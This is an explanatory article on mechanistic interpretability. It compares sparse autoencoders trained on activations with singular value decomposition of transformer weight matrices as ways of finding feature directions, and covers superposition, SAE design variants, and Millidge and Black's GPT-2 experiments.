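# Sparse autoencoders and singular vectors as ways of finding feature directions in neural networks

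## What a feature direction is, and two ways of looking for one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. As it runs, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, try to find out what these numbers stand for. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Much of the work in this field assumes that a model represents many properties of its input as directions in that space, so that the point lies further along a particular direction when the corresponding property is present. These directions come from training and are not chosen by engineers, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder learns candidate directions from numbers recorded while the model runs. Singular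 value decomposition computes candidates from the model's weights, which are the numbers that stay fixed once training ends.

### Activations and weights

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at a given layer and token while it runs. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. These components communicate through the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated as a shared channel. It is a running sum. For each token it starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and then every head and every MLP adds its output to it. No component overwrites the stream. A component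 reads by multiplying the stream by one matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another and adding that back. (A normalisation step rescales the vector before each reading; interpretability work mostly folds it into the matrices.)

An MLP has an input matrix and an output matrix. If h is the residual stream at some token, the MLP adds

W_out · f(W_in · h + b) + c

where b and c are constant vectors and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The function ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron and gives the direction in the residual stream that excites it. The matching column of W_out gives the direction that the neuron adds back.

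An attention head has four matrices that work in two pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, or QK matrix, determines where the head attends. The score between the current token's vector x and an earlier token's vector y is xᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)y, and the head converts its scores into attention weights that add up to one. The product W_O W_V, or OV matrix, determines what the head copies. It turns y into the vector that the head adds at the current token, scaled by the attention weight. Heads work internally in small spaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so both products are large matrices of low rank. In GPT-2 medium, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, and an OV matrix can pass on at most 64 independent directions.

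The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. If we rotated the whole space, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would compute the same function. Inside an MLP, however, the activation function f acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons.

### Features as directions

Features often do not line up with individual neurons. In vision networks, some neurons respond cleanly to one thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition to the definition, calling a neuron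 polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both.

"Toy Models of Superposition" considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It settled for the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature can be defined more loosely as a property of the input that a model represents and uses, such as "this is a person's name". Its feature direction is the vector in activation space along which the model represents it.

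According to the linear representation hypothesis, such directions exist. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each f is the value of a feature on the current input and each w is a fixed direction. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". There is also a reason to expect linearity. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs before it does anything else, so a later layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

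The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature, and the weak form covers only some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and judges the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak form has much more support. Researchers have repeatedly found single vectors that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness or refusal, and have shifted the matching behaviour by pushing activations along them. Sparse autoencoders and singular vectors both depend on the weak form, since both return single directions. If a model stores something along a curve, or across several dimensions that only make sense together, either method will at best split it across several directions.

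### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

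The 2022 toy models showed a network making this trade. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then recover them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with larger penalties for errors on the more important features. With five features and two dimensions the outcome depended on sparsity, that is, on how often each feature was zero:

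- When features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a perpendicular direction each and dropped the other three.
- At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU none of this happened. A purely linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

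A smaller example shows why. Shi and colleagues take two features that are each either on or off, and store them in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear decoder takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second, so it is wrong only when both are on. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, this decoder recovers about 95 per cent of the variance of each. The best linear decoder recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

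Superposition is less certain in real models than its popularity suggests. Models are under pressure towards it because they have far more neurons than residual stream dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

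More direct evidence comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, then multiplied out the direct connection from each input token to each possible next token. The strongest connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Training would not be expected to produce this connection in isolation, and the researchers attribute it to the tokens having to share 256 dimensions.

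### Singular value decomposition, and how it differs from PCA

Any matrix W can take the form of a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

This sum is the singular value decomposition (SVD) of W. When W multiplies an activation h, each term takes the component of h along the input direction v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and outputs the result along the output direction u. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths, called singular values, are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. The number of terms equals the rank of W, so an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has at most 64. Keeping only the first k terms gives the best rank-k approximation to W, which is the usual reason for looking at the top terms first.

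The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares the terms to MLP neurons, which also read along one direction and write along another. Unlike the terms, a neuron applies a nonlinear function between reading and writing. An MLP also commonly has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' directions must overlap, while singular vectors are orthogonal.

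Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the SVD to activations instead of weights. It stacks activations recorded on many texts as the rows of a matrix, subtracts the average row, and takes the SVD of the result. The resulting input directions, called principal components, are the directions along which the activations vary most, so they depend on the texts. The singular vectors of a weight matrix depend only on the weights. They describe which directions the matrix amplifies, even if activations never have large components along them. Activations can also vary a lot from token to token along a direction that has little effect on a particular head's output.

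A network's weights and activations are related, since training fits the weights to the data. *Small Singular Values Matter*, a 2025 analysis of pretrained transformers, compared the singular values of weight matrices with those expected by chance. It found differences among the largest values and, unexpectedly, among the smallest. In both ranges, the corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the principal directions of the activations.

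### Learning directions from data, or reading them off the weights

The data route starts by running the model on a large body of text and storing its activations at some chosen point. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its training objective rewards accuracy and penalises using many directions at once. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has an encoder direction that detects something in the activation and a decoder direction that writes it into the reconstruction. The dictionary can have far more directions than the activation has dimensions, and the directions need not be perpendicular, so in structure at least, an SAE is suited to features in superposition. The result depends on the texts used and on how the training went.

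Looking for directions in the weights requires neither. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, reasoned that a model's weights are linear maps acting on its representations, and that a weight matrix acts most strongly on its top singular vectors. Some of the main directions the network uses should therefore be visible in the weights alone. For an MLP's input matrix, the candidates are the directions it reads; for the output matrix, they are the directions it writes. An OV matrix supplies both. One can then interpret a candidate by checking which tokens it promotes. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads and MLPs into singular directions to find separate computations within one component, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) presents the SVD of MLP weights as a substitute for SAEs that takes less compute and avoids their approximation errors.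 However, one matrix yields no more directions than its rank, and they are all perpendicular.

### When two directions are the same feature

The quickest test of whether an SAE direction and a singular vector of a weight matrix represent the same feature is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically score within a few hundredths of zero, so a score of 0.3 is far above chance, but the directions are still far from identical. Another test is whether both directions are active on the same inputs. A third, causal test is to push activations along each direction, or remove that direction from them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way.

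The tests can disagree for reasons other than noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the direction that represents a feature from the direction that best detects it. In its example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A perfect detector for "cat" has to be perpendicular to "happy", so it tilts away from the "cat" direction. If the "cat" and "happy" directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a perfect "cat" detector in the same plane has a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the "cat" direction. We should expect similar gaps between an encoder direction and a direction that an attention head writes.

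Cosine similarity also depends on the choice of coordinates. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have cosine similarity 0.8. If the matrix applied to these vectors shrinks the first axis by the same factor, the model's outputs do not change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this freedom to change coordinates in a model's final layer, where a compensating change to the context vectors can cancel any invertible change to the token vectors. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" to choose one geometry. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that this makes the directions that detect a concept comparable with those that steer it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation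 hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their term of the SVD unchanged, so a fair comparison has to ignore it. But in the toy models, two unrelated features sometimes pointed in opposite directions, and a comparison that ignores sign would count them as one.

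When features often occur together, two detectors firing on the same inputs is weak evidence that they represent the same feature. In a corpus where nearly all the Cyrillic text is Russian, a detector for the alphabet and a detector for the language are hard to tell apart, though a model may use them for different things. Causal tests give better evidence of how the model uses a direction, but they do not identify a direction uniquely either. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only place where refusal is represented. For example, two directions might both make a refusal more likely, one because it marks the request as dangerous and the other because it produces the apology.

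## The case for learning features from activations

The case for sparse autoencoders starts from the observation that most features are absent from most text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in its dataset were in Arabic script, so a feature for Arabic would be inactive nearly all the time. If a model stores its features as directions, and only a few features are active on any one token, then each activation is close to a sum of a few directions. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary, so those entries should end up at or near the model's feature directions.

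An activation of 512 numbers is usually enough to determine the strengths of 4,096 features if all but a handful of those strengths are zero. Without that condition, infinitely many combinations of strengths normally add up to the same vector. Recovering the strengths when the feature directions are known is called compressed sensing. Finding the directions as well is called sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists were already using in the 1990s to study vision.

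Bricken and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of training models that have no superposition to undo. They pushed neurons to fire rarely, in the extreme case one at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things because mixing features can lower the loss. Suppose a model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and the text contains four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on the first two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers therefore left the model as it was and looked for features in its activations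 after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it turns an activation x into a reconstruction x̂ in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder first subtracts a constant vector b_d, which starts out near the centre of the recorded activations. For each latent, it then takes the dot product with the latent's encoder direction (a row of W_e) and adds a bias. A ReLU turns this sum into the latent's activation. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its decoder direction (a column of W_d), sums the products, and adds b_d back.

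Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, known as the L1 penalty, charges for every bit of latent activation, and λ sets the price. It would be more direct to charge for the number of active latents. However, as Barez and colleagues explain, that number doesn't change when an activation moves slightly, so gradient descent, which learns from the effects of tiny changes, would get no signal from it. The L1 penalty has a loophole of its own: the SAE could halve every latent's activation and double the length of every decoder direction, which would cut the penalty without making anything sparser. To close it, researchers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1.

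The researcher chooses the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from one to 256 latents per neuron. Wider dictionaries take more compute to train and pick up rarer features, though they also split broad features into narrower ones.

Older dictionary-learning methods run a new search for the best combination of directions on every input, which is too slow for the billions of activations a language model can supply. An SAE needs only one pass through its encoder. Bricken and colleagues also preferred SAEs because they worried that a powerful search might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations. An SAE has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as able as the model to extract features from superposition.

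### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and three features, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Suppose also that an SAE has three latents, uses the feature directions for both its encoder and decoder, and has all its biases set to zero.

When the first feature is active alone, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three encoder directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so only one latent is active, and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0). The other two features work the same way. The dictionary therefore fits three features in two dimensions, where at most two directions can be perpendicular. Without the ReLU, all three latents would contribute, and the decoder would return (1.5, 0).

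The trick fails when two or more features are active at once. If the first two are active, the activation is (0.5, 0.866) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right latents are active but at half their proper strength. If all three are active, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method could distinguish this activation from that of an input with no active features. These failures matter less when features are sparser. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.7 per cent of inputs.

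### Why the encoder and decoder directions differ

The example used the same directions to detect features and to define them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) built their SAEs this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that defines it. Sharing the weights also halved the memory the SAE needed and removed any doubt about which direction to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, but some on MLP activations.

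Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder directions separate. The features in the triangle are easy to tell apart because each gives a negative reading on the other two latents. Overlapping directions, like those for "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example, are harder. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, a latent that read along the "cat" direction would get 0.9 when only "happy" was active at strength 1. A bias of −0.9 would remove this false reading, but the latent would then read only 0.1 when only "cat" was active at the same strength. Tilting the encoder direction away from "happy" avoids the problem. The decoder direction doesn't need to tilt, since it only has to reproduce what the model stored.

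Trained SAEs show this tilt. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder directions were similar, but their encoder directions were less so. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that an SAE he trained on another one-layer model had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. Comparing an SAE with a weight matrix therefore requires choosing which direction to use. The decoder direction is the better guess at how the model represents the feature, while the encoder direction is better for detecting it.

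### From planted features to language models

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether such a simple network could recover directions they had built into the data. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They gave the SAE only artificial activations, each made by adding up a few of these directions, five on average, with random strengths between 0 and 1. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together.

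The researchers scored the result by finding the dictionary direction closest to each planted one and averaging these best cosine similarities. Perfect recovery would score 1 on this measure, the mean max cosine similarity. The SAE recovered the planted directions almost completely for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true number of features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too small, an SAE could rebuild the data accurately from the wrong directions. This is good evidence that sparsity is what singles out the features, at least on data built to have the structure that an SAE assumes.

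The true features of real activations are unknown, so for the MLP activations of a 31-million-parameter language model, the researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another. They reasoned that correct dictionaries would agree, since there is only one right answer but many wrong ones. Agreement never rose above about 0.4, and Sharkey later suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough. In early 2023, *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, described work on a much smaller model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and listed a sample of the latents found. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to the 9 in dates of the form 19xx. A third responded both to equations and to words about the brain.

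Clearer evidence came in September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents scored higher on average than principal components and other baselines on an automated test of interpretability, most clearly in the early layers. They worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Training an SAE took 5 to 50 million activations and less than an hour on one GPU. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 read five passages that activated it strongly and write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on ten passages, half of them chosen at random, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, a latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions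 performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

They also ran a causal test. The model had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to someone, after an opening that mentions Alice and Bob. The researchers ran it on a second version, with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and recorded the latents. They then went back to the first version and moved a chosen set of latents to their values from the second:

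x′ = x + Σ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ

where f and f′ are a latent's activations on the two versions and d is its decoder direction. Changing a fairly small number of latents brought the model's predictions closer to those for "Vanessa" than changing the same number of principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit did not come merely from learning a dictionary.

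These SAEs still lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of likely candidates for the next token) rose from 25 to 40. Reconstruction accuracy fell smoothly as they increased the sparsity penalty, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one.

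### One layer in detail

A month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a more detailed study of a smaller model. The model had one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its MLP activations, and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents.

One latent in the SAE responded to Arabic script. Arabic tokens were rare in the data, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its highest observed value visibly changed the model's output. The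 researchers also trained a second model from a different random start and trained an SAE on its activations. This SAE also had an Arabic latent, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

An SAE is trained only on activations, with no information about what the rest of the model does with them. In principle, it might learn patterns in the text that the model never uses, so the latents' effects on the model's output are an important check. If a latent that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the SAE can't have been fitted to produce that match. Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence that the latents reflect how the model works, but they stayed agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

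The Arabic latent in "Towards Monosemanticity" was chosen partly because it was easy to study, so the paper also examines random latents. One of the researchers scored latents and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation instead of just the strongest. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The gap was smaller on a related task, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read a description of a latent or neuron and had to say whether it promotes a given token. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

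The researchers also measured how much of the MLP's contribution to predicting text the SAE preserved. They compared how much worse the model predicted text when they replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and when they deleted the activations. By this measure, the dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution, and one of 131,072 recovered 94.5 per cent. These percentages overstate the SAE's performance, because a model with its only MLP deleted is a very weak baseline. In informal experiments, the researchers reached similarly high figures by training a new transformer with a small MLP.

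### Shrunken activations, dead latents and later designs

The L1 penalty penalizes a latent for how active it is as well as for being active at all, which distorts the SAE's output. A reader of Conjecture's report gave the example of an SAE with one latent that has to reproduce the number 2. If its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess x, the loss is (2 − x)² + x, which is smallest at x = 1.5. In general, if the penalty has weight λ, the best guess is too low by λ/2, so strong features come out too weak and features with a strength below λ/2 disappear. Looking back on the report, Sharkey named this undershooting as one of the problems that SAEs had left unsolved.

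Several designs avoid shrinking the values of active latents by deciding separately which latents are active and how active they should be. Barez and colleagues survey the main ones. Gated SAEs use separate weights for the two decisions. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold, output zero below it, and leave the value unchanged above it. Suppose four latents have values of 3.0, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2 before the final step. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 sets the last two to zero but also reduces the first two to 2.5 and 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the same two to zero and keeps 3.0 and 1.2. A small change in the threshold usually leaves the output unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. JumpReLU SAEs therefore use an artificial slope during training, and they need more tuning than the other designs.

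A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each input, setting the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. Published values of k commonly run from 32 to 150. But a full stop gets as many latents as a dense technical phrase. BatchTopK SAEs instead keep the largest values across a batch of inputs, averaging k per input. If k is 2 and a second input has values of 2.8, 2.5, 2.0 and 0.1, the four largest values are 3.0 from the first input and 2.8, 2.5 and 2.0 from the second. The first input then keeps one latent and the second keeps three. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the result for one input no longer depends on the others in the batch.

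Dead latents are a separate problem. A latent that is zero on every input gets no gradient through the ReLU, so it stays inactive and wastes a place in the dictionary. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead latents at 10 to 50 per cent in a poorly tuned SAE. They attribute this to unlucky starting weights, a penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from latents that already represent the common patterns. Cunningham and colleagues had so many dead latents on MLP activations that in some dictionaries the remaining latents no longer outnumbered the neurons.

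Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They reset each one to point at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and gave it small encoder weights so that it would disturb the other latents as little as possible. Other remedies are to raise the sparsity penalty gradually or to use BatchTopK, which can use more latents for complicated inputs. Latents that do fire may still be useless. In Nanda's SAE none were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

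### Larger models and current uses

In 2023 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the model itself.

Two projects in 2024 showed that the method could scale. Gao and colleagues introduced TopK SAEs and trained them on activations from GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. According to a published summary of the paper, they trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The largest had more than 8,000 times as many latents as the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues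 had studied in detail seven months earlier.

Many researchers now use SAEs that others have trained. The largest open collections are Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its 2025 successor for Gemma 3. Both use JumpReLU. Llama Scope provides TopK SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Users can look up individual latents on Neuronpedia, a public site, and read descriptions of them, many written by language models.

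As of late 2026, Barez and colleagues see the main use for SAEs as exploratory discovery, in which researchers look for a model's features without starting from a list. They consider a probe trained on labelled examples more direct for a concept chosen in advance. For monitoring a model in use, they suggest small dictionaries, which take little compute to run. Related methods have replaced SAEs for some other tasks. Transcoders are the usual choice for MLP layers. Crosscoders learn one set of latents for several layers or for two models at once, and can show what two models share and where they differ. Designers of SAEs have mostly competed on reconstruction at the same sparsity, but better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful for such tasks.

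Some recent work changes the model to fit the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed SAE so that the model's activations are sparse combinations of the decoder directions. A 2026 method trains the model and the SAE together and pushes the decoder directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but they are features of a model that the researchers have altered.

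## The case for reading features from the weights

A direction can affect what a language model does only if some weight matrix reads from it, which is a reason to look for feature directions in the matrices themselves. Beren Millidge and Sid Black, researchers at Conjecture, tried this on GPT-2 medium in November 2022 and compared it to static analysis, in which engineers check source code without running it. They acknowledged that researchers can learn from the weights which transformations a model could apply to any input, but not what it does with a particular sentence.

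### From a matrix to a list of tokens

The method computes the SVD of one weight matrix and keeps the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. These are the input directions of an MLP's input matrix, the output directions of its output matrix, or the input or output directions of an OV matrix.

The next step is to multiply the chosen vector u by the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream after the last layer into a score (a logit) for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If w is a token's row in that matrix, the token's score is w · u. Sorting the scores puts the tokens that u promotes most at the top. The tokens at the bottom are worth reading too, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

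Millidge and Black started with the singular vectors that have the largest singular values. The first input direction is the one the matrix stretches most, and the second is the one it stretches most among directions perpendicular to the first.

Dar, Geva and colleagues had already read weights as tokens in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), where they projected all of GPT-2 medium's weights into the vocabulary. They read each MLP neuron separately and split each OV matrix into 64 parts, one for each internal coordinate of the head. Millidge and Black tried the published code and thought that most neurons still gave unrelated tokens.

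For attention heads, there is also a mathematical reason to prefer singular vectors to internal coordinates. We can rotate the small space inside a head by changing W_V, and undo the rotation in W_O. This changes all 64 coordinates without changing what the head does. The product W_O W_V stays the same, so its SVD does too.

Suppose a head turns a feature along p into an output along a, with strength 3, and a feature along q into an output along b, with strength 1. Suppose also that p is perpendicular to q, and a to b, and that all four have length 1. The OV matrix is

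3apᵀ + bqᵀ

but the same matrix can also take the form

½(3a + b)(p + q)ᵀ + ½(3a − b)(p − q)ᵀ

A split along internal coordinates might return either version. In the second, each part mixes the two features, and the two output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The SVD requires perpendicular directions on both sides, which rules out the second version, and it returns a, b, p and q. This works only because the features in the example are perpendicular and differ in strength.

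### What the lists contain

Some of the clearest token lists came from block 22, near the end of GPT-2 medium's 24 blocks. Head 10 mostly deals with writing and media. Its second singular vector promotes words about writing, its third and fourth promote words about recordings, its fifth and sixth promote words about journals, newspapers and reading, and its seventh promotes words about social media, especially Twitter. Head 8 is mainly about places, though one of its vectors is about computer operating systems. Head 3 has no overall theme, but its individual vectors are about cold, rain, the undead, and dogs and other animals. In head 2, some vectors follow patterns of punctuation and others make no obvious sense.

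The first singular vector of a head was usually uninformative. One end typically held the most frequent tokens in the language and the other end the least frequent. Something similar seems to happen in image models. In a comment on the work, Davis Brown reported that the top singular direction was also less interpretable in vision networks, and that in one of them it tended to pick up a fur or hair texture common to many classes of image. The direction in which the matrix acts most may therefore represent something that nearly every input shares, which is important to the model but not much of a feature.

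MLPs covered a wider mix of topics than heads did, with one direction for politics, for example, and another for online business. Themes in the heads often began to fade after about 30 singular vectors, while those in the MLPs lasted beyond 50 but had mostly gone by 100. The method worked much less well on QK matrices, perhaps because where a head attends often depends on position or syntax rather than topic.

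Opposite directions along the same singular vector sometimes represented different concepts. In head 3, one direction of a vector was about fire and the other about ice. Elhage and colleagues' toy models also stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, which does little harm if the two rarely occur together. Counting singular vectors therefore understates how many features they can represent by up to a factor of two.

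As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random matrices and found no themes. This rules out the possibility that the unembedding matrix makes any direction look meaningful, but it doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other directions in the same space. A harder test would be to choose random directions within the 64-dimensional space that a head writes to and check whether their token lists are less readable than those of the singular vectors. A head that deals mainly with writing and media might give readable lists in almost any direction.

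One reader of the work raised a related doubt, pointing out that latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, also produces readable themes. It takes the SVD of a table of how often each word appears in each document. The tendency of certain words to appear together may be enough to explain some of the lists, particularly the loose ones that Millidge and Black called "association clusters", such as words typical of sports reports.

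### Labels by hand and by GPT-3

Millidge and Black estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in the later blocks were interpretable. To check the MLPs more carefully, they labelled the first 40 input directions in each of the 24 blocks by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected directions whose top tokens had several clear themes, and usually rejected doubtful cases.

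The share of directions that passed rose almost steadily with depth. In about block 5 and earlier, most directions didn't make sense, and many of the readable ones dealt with grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly" or fragments of words. Across the singular vectors, the share was low for the first, highest in the middle, and lower again towards the fortieth.

They then automated the labelling so that they could cover more models. They gave GPT-3 the top tokens of each direction, prompted it to name a common theme or answer that there was none, and used a second prompt to check the answer. They ran this on the first 30 directions of every MLP in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. The share of directions with a theme was again higher in later blocks, often rising from 40 or 50 per cent to 80 or 90. But the inverted U disappeared, and in all three models GPT-3 found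 a theme in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of directions, whatever their rank.

The researchers called this a major inconsistency. GPT-3 tended to invent themes, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. The instructions may also have contributed, because one worked example in the prompt gave "prepositions" as the correct answer for a list of very common tokens ("the", "and", "a", "in" and so on). The first singular vector tends to give lists like this, and the human labellers had marked them as uninterpretable.

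Neither set of labels is strong evidence for exact percentages. The human labellers knew which method they were testing, and they did not apply the same procedure to neurons. Bricken and colleagues later scored SAE latents and neurons blind, which was a better design in this respect. But in both sets of labels, a large share of the top directions have a theme, and themes are more common in later blocks.

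### Deleting a singular vector

A readable list might still describe a direction that the model barely uses. Because a matrix is the sum of its SVD terms, we can test this by subtracting one of them:

W′ = W − σuvᵀ

Deleting one singular vector from a weight matrix leaves the other terms of its decomposition unchanged. Millidge and Black deleted the fire vector from head 3 in block 22 and gave the model a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. The model's log-probability for "fire" fell much further than when they deleted other vectors from the same head. Deleting the ice vector raised the log-probability for "fire".

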